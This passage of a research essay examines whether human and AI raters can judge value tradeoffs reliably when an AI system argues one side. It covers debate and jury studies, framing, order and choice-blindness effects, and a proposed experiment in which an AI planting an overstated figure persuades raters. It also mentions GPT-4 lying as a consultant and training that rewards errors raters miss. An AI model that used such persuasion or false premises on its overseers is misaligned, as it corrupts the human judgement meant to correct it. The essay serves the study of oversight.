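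Carro and colleagues tested some of the ideas in a paper on juries by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Voting raised the human judges' accuracy after a debate. But in panels of copies of one AI model, voting preserved the mistake when most of the copies shared a false belief. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. When the panels mixed several models with different invented backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't say which mattered. Enlarging panels from three to seven judges made no significant difference. Requiring three copies of a model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

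*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same weakness in AI panels that evaluate other models' work. The judges' errors were so correlated that the best single judge did better than the panel. Under a standard statistical formula, nine votes with an average pairwise correlation of about 0.44 carry as much information as two independent votes.

These tests leave out the worst case, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider crucial. In Carro's experiments, the debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't look for the claims a jury was most likely to misjudge. Carro and colleagues accept that their results therefore describe average performance.

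When a diverse group votes on a value tradeoff, the result also depends on which values are most common in the group. On a factual question, people with different backgrounds may make different mistakes, which cancel out. But Maya and Tom disagree about the hospital because they give fairness different weights, and neither weight need be a mistake. A large jury will usually choose A if 60 per cent of the people eligible for it think like Maya, and B if 60 per cent think like Tom. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) mentions earlier work on whether AI systems could gain moral expertise from crowdsourced judgements, which ran into the same issue because it is unclear why the crowd's view should be binding when people reasonably disagree.

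In "AI alignment is a human problem", Voudouris and colleagues list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI systems. A diverse jury could reduce biased judgement by including people who notice the false survival figure or the missing ages. It can't settle contested values this way, because the result will depend on how many jurors think like Maya and how many like Tom, and somebody has to choose the jurors.

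## What can be measured when no answer is ever revealed?

Even without knowing the right answer to a value tradeoff, researchers can show that raters sometimes get it wrong. To do this, they need two groups of raters who hear different sides of the same question. The gap between the groups' verdicts sets a minimum on how often raters are mistaken.

Suppose researchers randomly assign raters to hear either programme A or programme B defended. In the first group 70 per cent back A, and in the second only 40 per cent do, so the swing is 30 points. Because chance decided who heard what, each group shows roughly what the other would have done after hearing the other side. Every rater then belongs to one of four types:

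| Type of rater | Verdict after hearing A defended | Verdict after hearing B defended |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |
| Follower | A | B |
| Contrarian | B | A |

The 70 per cent who back A in the first group are the "always A" raters plus the followers. The 40 per cent who back A in the second are the "always A" raters plus the contrarians. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves followers minus contrarians, which is 30 per cent. So at least 30 per cent of raters must be followers, and more if there are any contrarians.

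If only one programme is right for a follower, she is wrong when the arguer defends the other one. When arguers defend each side half the time, followers are wrong half the time on average, which alone makes the average error rate at least 15 per cent. Contrarians are also wrong half the time, and raters who never change may be wrong every time. Their errors can only raise the average, so it is at least half the swing.

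The right answer can differ from person to person. Suppose 40 per cent of raters always choose programme A, 30 per cent always choose B, and 30 per cent choose whichever one they see argued for. If those who always choose A have values like Maya's and those who always choose B have values like Tom's, both are right by their own values. Only the followers make mistakes, on average half the time, so the average error is exactly 15 per cent. If A is right for everybody, 30 per cent of the group shown the argument for A and 60 per cent of the group shown the argument for B are wrong, an average of 45 per cent. If B is right for everybody, the average is 55 per cent. A realist who believes in a single right answer can therefore conclude that at least 45 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, without knowing which ones.

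This derivation extends an argument by Demaree-Cotton (2016) in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* and doesn't come from the experiments described so far. She points out that two inconsistent moral beliefs can't both be true, even if nobody knows which is false. In her example, 90 per cent of people call an action right under one description, but only 20 per cent do under another. She infers that the description determines the judgement of 70 per cent of people, each of whom can be right under only one of the two descriptions.

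Demaree-Cotton treats the difference as the actual share of people whose judgement would change, but it is only a minimum, because contrarians cancel out some of the followers. In the hospital example, followers could make up 30 to 60 per cent of raters. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers can't accurately measure framing effects by comparing separate groups alone, and they tested the same people under both descriptions. This method counts the changes directly, though a person who remembers her first verdict may repeat it to be consistent.

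### When the bound fails

The bound fails if both programmes are permissible. If A and B are on a par, as Chang thinks some options are, a rater can approve A after one argument and B after another without making a mistake. Researchers can partly avoid this by asking which programme is better and allowing the answer "neither". A rater who says "A is better" in one case and "B is better" in the other is wrong at least once, even if the programmes are on a par.

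The bound also fails if the argument changes which choice is right for the rater. On some subjectivist accounts, the right choice depends on what she values now. An argument that makes her care more about fairness could then make B right for her, while a different argument would have made A right. The bound still holds if the right choice depends on what she valued before hearing the argument.

A third problem arises if "right" means justified by what the rater was told. Someone who hears only that A helps 100 people may reasonably choose A, and someone who hears only that B's patients are in their twenties may reasonably choose B. The bound is on wrong verdicts, including those people reach by reasoning well from incomplete information.

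Even when the bound holds, it applies only to experiments where arguers defend each side equally often. If a system argued for A 90 per cent of the time, the minimum would be a tenth of the swing (3 per cent) instead of half, because the followers might all be people who should choose A. If it always argued for A, the minimum would be zero.

The bound also doesn't show that the arguments did any harm, because a rater who would otherwise have guessed at random is wrong half the time with or without an arguer to follow. The minimum error is itself an estimate, since researchers calculate it from an estimated swing. With 200 raters in each group, the 95 per cent interval for a 30-point swing runs from about 21 to 39 points, so the minimum error could be from about 10 to 20 per cent.

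A swing of zero does not prove that raters are accurate. If 60 per cent of raters back A whichever side they hear, and B is right for everybody, then 60 per cent are wrong in both groups. This could happen because raters share a bias that neither arguer challenges, or because as many raters go against the argument they hear as follow it. Schwitzgebel (2012) made a similar point in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*. When a reader suggested warning philosophers about order effects, he replied that their answers might then become stable without tracking the moral truth.

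### How far can the true error rate exceed the minimum?

When questions have an answer key, researchers can compare the minimum number of mistakes with the actual number. Liu and colleagues added a rhetorical tactic to one side or the other of a debate and reported a shift of 8.6 points. That figure is already half the difference between the two conditions, so the full swing is about 17 points and the minimum error rate is 8.6 per cent, not 4.3. The actual error rate was about 48 per cent if the two speaking orders were equally common.

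In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted about 88 per cent of the correct answers that human consultants defended and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, judges accepted 64 per cent of all the answers, which anyone could count without the answer key. The swing is twice that figure minus 100, or 28 points. With only half the answers right, judges must have been wrong at least 14 per cent of the time. Measured against the answer key, they were wrong 26 per cent of the time.

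With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges accepted only about 43.5 per cent of the answers it argued for, a swing of minus 13 points. A negative swing also implies mistakes, because a judge who always rejects the consultant's answer is wrong as often as one who always accepts it. This swing implies an error rate of at least about 6.5 per cent. The actual rate was about 19.5 per cent.

In these three cases, the true error rate was roughly two, three and six times the minimum, so researchers can't estimate the error rate on a value tradeoff by multiplying the minimum by a standard factor.

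### Reversing the order of cases

When people's verdicts change depending on which side's argument they read, the change is hard to interpret because the arguments may contain different good reasons. The order in which people consider two cases usually gives no reason for either verdict, so a change caused by order is better evidence of error.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), and again with a new sample in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). For the second study, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated how bad it was to flip the switch in the trolley problem and to push someone into the trolley's path.

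When participants saw the switch case first, 24 per cent rated the two acts as equally bad, compared with 45 per cent when they saw the push first. People who had just condemned the push tended to condemn the switch too, but people who had just accepted the switch mostly still condemned the push. If the order doesn't affect whether the acts are equally bad, the 21-point difference means that at least 10.5 per cent of answers were wrong, averaged across the two orders.

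Philosophers did no better than other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave equal ratings in one order and 56 per cent in the other. There were only 99 of them, however, and the data don't establish that the order affected them more than other philosophers. A later test of moral philosophers, summarised in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), suggested at most that experts resist some irrelevant factors in some circumstances.

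It is less clear whether order also changes people's principles. Both experiments asked about the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the switch case first, and 46 per cent after seeing the push case first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to sway people in the same direction, the gap grew to 70 against 28 per cent. But in 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect had disappeared.

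The 2015 experiment also varied the wording of a choice between two public health programmes for a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the wording gave the number who would die, and 32 per cent when it gave the number who would be saved.

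The swing is 47 points, but the bound may not apply. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person could reasonably think either choice permissible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also discuss a suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two groups were responding to different information. They reply that experts should then have shown smaller effects, and the same wording should have had the same effect whether people saw it first or second, but neither was true.

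These are large effects, and wording probably matters less in most moral judgements. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on framing and moral judgement, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. At 0.22, the average person in one group scores higher than about 59 per cent of the other group.

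Comparing options can also reverse people's rankings. *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies with 719 participants. People who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few, but the ranking reversed when they considered the acts together. RLHF raters usually compare two answers, so developers could ask another group to rate each answer alone and see whether the same one wins.

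Reversal tests show when a judgement depends on order or presentation, but not which version produces the better judgement. They also miss any bias that works the same way in both versions. In the hospital example, a rater who never thinks about the patients' ages will give the same verdict in either order.

### Would raters notice if someone reversed their verdict?

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested how closely people keep track of their own moral views. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. By the time participants turned back to the first page to discuss some of their answers, a hidden paper slip had come away, reversing two of the statements. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed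 that it should be permitted.

Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, which psychologists call choice blindness. Three people who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of what participants had said, and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even when participants had given the most extreme rating on the scale, they missed the reversal 31 per cent of the time. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

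The result shows that someone can give a fluent, sincere explanation for a verdict she didn't reach. Developers who ask raters to explain their choices therefore can't assume that the explanation gives the reason for the choice. The result doesn't show that participants had no real moral views. Hall and colleagues resist that conclusion because the statements covered issues then prominent in the Swedish news, and the average reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points. A person may also trust a form in her own handwriting more than her memory.

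*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a similar trick on 50 people, who compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91 per cent of these swaps.

The figure doesn't measure how often RLHF data are wrong, though Wu takes it as a warning about such data. Participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary rating websites don't swap people's answers. Participants were also reading unfamiliar text and could no longer see the two answers together, so many may have forgotten which they had picked. Some of their explanations still fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. The experiment is better evidence that people hold these preferences weakly.

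Wu also reversed some of the choices used to train reward models. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered a model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversals did far more damage when they affected close calls, which persuasion can probably change most easily. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss a good deal of damage.

A choice-blindness test can show which verdicts a rater doesn't hold firmly, but not which verdicts are wrong. In the hospital example, one rater might miss the swap because she thinks the programmes are nearly equal, and she could be right. Another might notice it because she is firmly convinced by a bad argument.

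### Planting a false premise

Researchers can check part of a rater's judgment by putting a checkable factual mistake in an argument about values. For example, a system could tell one group of raters that A's patients gain 1.3 years each, when the trial found one year, and give another group the same argument with the correct figure. After the verdicts, researchers would ask the raters how large they think the gain was. The answers would show how many raters accepted the false figure, and the difference in support for A between the groups would show how much it affected their verdicts.

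The test would be more informative if the researchers then told the misled raters the correct figure and let them revise their verdicts. Suppose 52 per cent still back A, compared with 44 per cent of those who heard the correct figure from the start. Both groups now have the same facts and have heard the same argument about values. They differ only in that one group once heard a false figure, which shouldn't affect which programme is right unless it changed what those raters value. The 8-point gap would mean that at least 8 per cent of raters were still giving a verdict that depended on whether they had heard the false figure, and that the average error rate across the two groups was at least 4 per cent.

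We can learn little from the test about raters who accept every correct figure but give fairness the wrong weight, if a weight can be wrong. Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than those a system learns to make during training, since training rewards mistakes that raters miss. A rater who catches the false figure may dismiss a sound argument too, just as some judges kept distrusting GPT-4 after catching it in a lie. A correction could therefore push her too far the other way.

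### Revealing the arguer's side, and waiting

A rater may follow an AI system's recommendation because she assumes that the system has compared both programmes and prefers one. Researchers could test this by telling her, after her verdict, that a coin toss decided which programme the system defended, and then letting her revise the verdict. If the swing fell from 30 points to 20, about a third of it would have depended on trusting the recommendation.

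The remaining 20 points would be harder to interpret. An argument can be good even if a coin toss decided who would make it, so a rater who keeps her verdict may be right, and one who changes it may be rejecting a good argument because she feels tricked. In the detective-story debates, judges who identified the side using a tactic chose that side less often, but nobody told them which side it was, so the finding doesn't show how disclosure would affect verdicts.

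Asking judges again after a delay can show whether their verdicts last, though a lasting verdict can still be wrong. Lyu and colleagues waited two weeks before collecting final ratings so that people would be less likely to repeat answers they remembered.

Delayed ratings also need a comparison group, because people change some of their answers even when no one persuades them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) studied this instability in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* If 15 per cent of raters who heard no argument reversed their verdict after two weeks, a 15 per cent reversal rate among persuaded raters would not be evidence for or against the arguer.

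### Comparing quick verdicts with considered ones

The most informative of these tests is probably to ask raters for a quick verdict after they hear one side, then give them correct figures, a strong case for each programme and plenty of time to reconsider. Researchers can count how many raters reverse their first verdict. If many do, that would be a reason to distrust quick verdicts.

The swing that remains after deliberation is also useful. By then both groups have seen the same facts and arguments, so the difference between them can't be a reasonable response to different information. If hearing A defended first still raises support for A by 8 points, the considered verdicts of at least 8 per cent of raters depend on which side they heard first. The average error is then at least 4 per cent, provided that the two choices aren't both permissible and that the first argument didn't change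 what was right for the raters.

More time to think may not help by itself. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The typical response time on the first trolley case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. These participants were less likely than the others to rate the two acts as equally bad (39 against 54 per cent), so the instructions affected their verdicts, but the order of the cases influenced both groups equally. A minute and a half of private thought is a weak test of deliberation, though, because it doesn't introduce any argument the person hadn't already considered.

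Everyone could still make the same mistake after longer deliberation. The result would also depend on who wrote the two cases. If neither case mentioned the patients' ages, raters could study both cases for a week and still overlook fairness. Inviting supporters of each programme to add whatever they think is missing would reduce this danger.

### An experiment on the hospital question

One experiment could combine most of these tests. Each rater would judge the hospital question and a factual question of similar length and difficulty, such as which of two treatments a complicated set of trial data supports. The researchers would know the answer to the factual question. With 1,600 raters, the experiment could run as follows:

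1. For each question, a coin toss decides which side an AI system will favour. The system writes many versions of that side's case and uses the most persuasive.
2. Half the raters hear only that case. The other half also hear an opponent, who writes one version and can reply.
3. In half the hospital sessions, the favoured side overstates the years its own patients gain by 30 per cent. A's patients supposedly gain 1.3 years each, or B's gain 13.
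4. Raters say which programme is better, or that neither is, and report the figures they believe.
5. The researchers correct any false figure and tell a random half of the raters about the coin toss. Everyone can revise their verdict.
6. Raters study a full case for each side, in random order, and give another verdict then and two weeks later. An additional group receives the correct figures but hears no arguments before its ratings, to show how much verdicts change anyway.

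The false figure for A would change Tom's verdict but not Maya's, as before. The false figure for B would change only Maya's verdict, because B would then score about 114 by her weights and A would score 100.

The swing here is the difference in support for a programme when the system favours it and when the system favours its rival. Comparing the hospital swing with the factual one, with and without an opponent, would test the competing views about whether the factual results carry over:

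| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| The two questions have similar swings, and an opponent reduces both by similar amounts | Persuasion works much the same way on value questions, and so does the benefit of debate |
| The hospital swing is larger, or an opponent reduces only the factual swing | Raters are easier to sway on value questions, or opponents protect them less |
| The hospital swing is much smaller, even without an opponent | Raters' knowledge of their own values makes them harder to sway |
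| The false figures change hospital verdicts, but the arguments have little effect without them | Factual mistakes carry over, but being swayed by arguments about values mostly doesn't |

The third result would need particular care, because a small swing could also mean that raters share a mistake neither side mentions. If verdicts changed a lot after raters studied both cases, that would be evidence against the idea that they knew their own values from the start.

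An experiment of this size could measure each of the main swings to within about 7 points, and the difference between two of them to within about 10. It would probably miss a small benefit from having an opponent. It would need many tradeoffs besides the hospital one, because a single memorable phrase, such as the one about raising a child, could produce most of the swing on one question.
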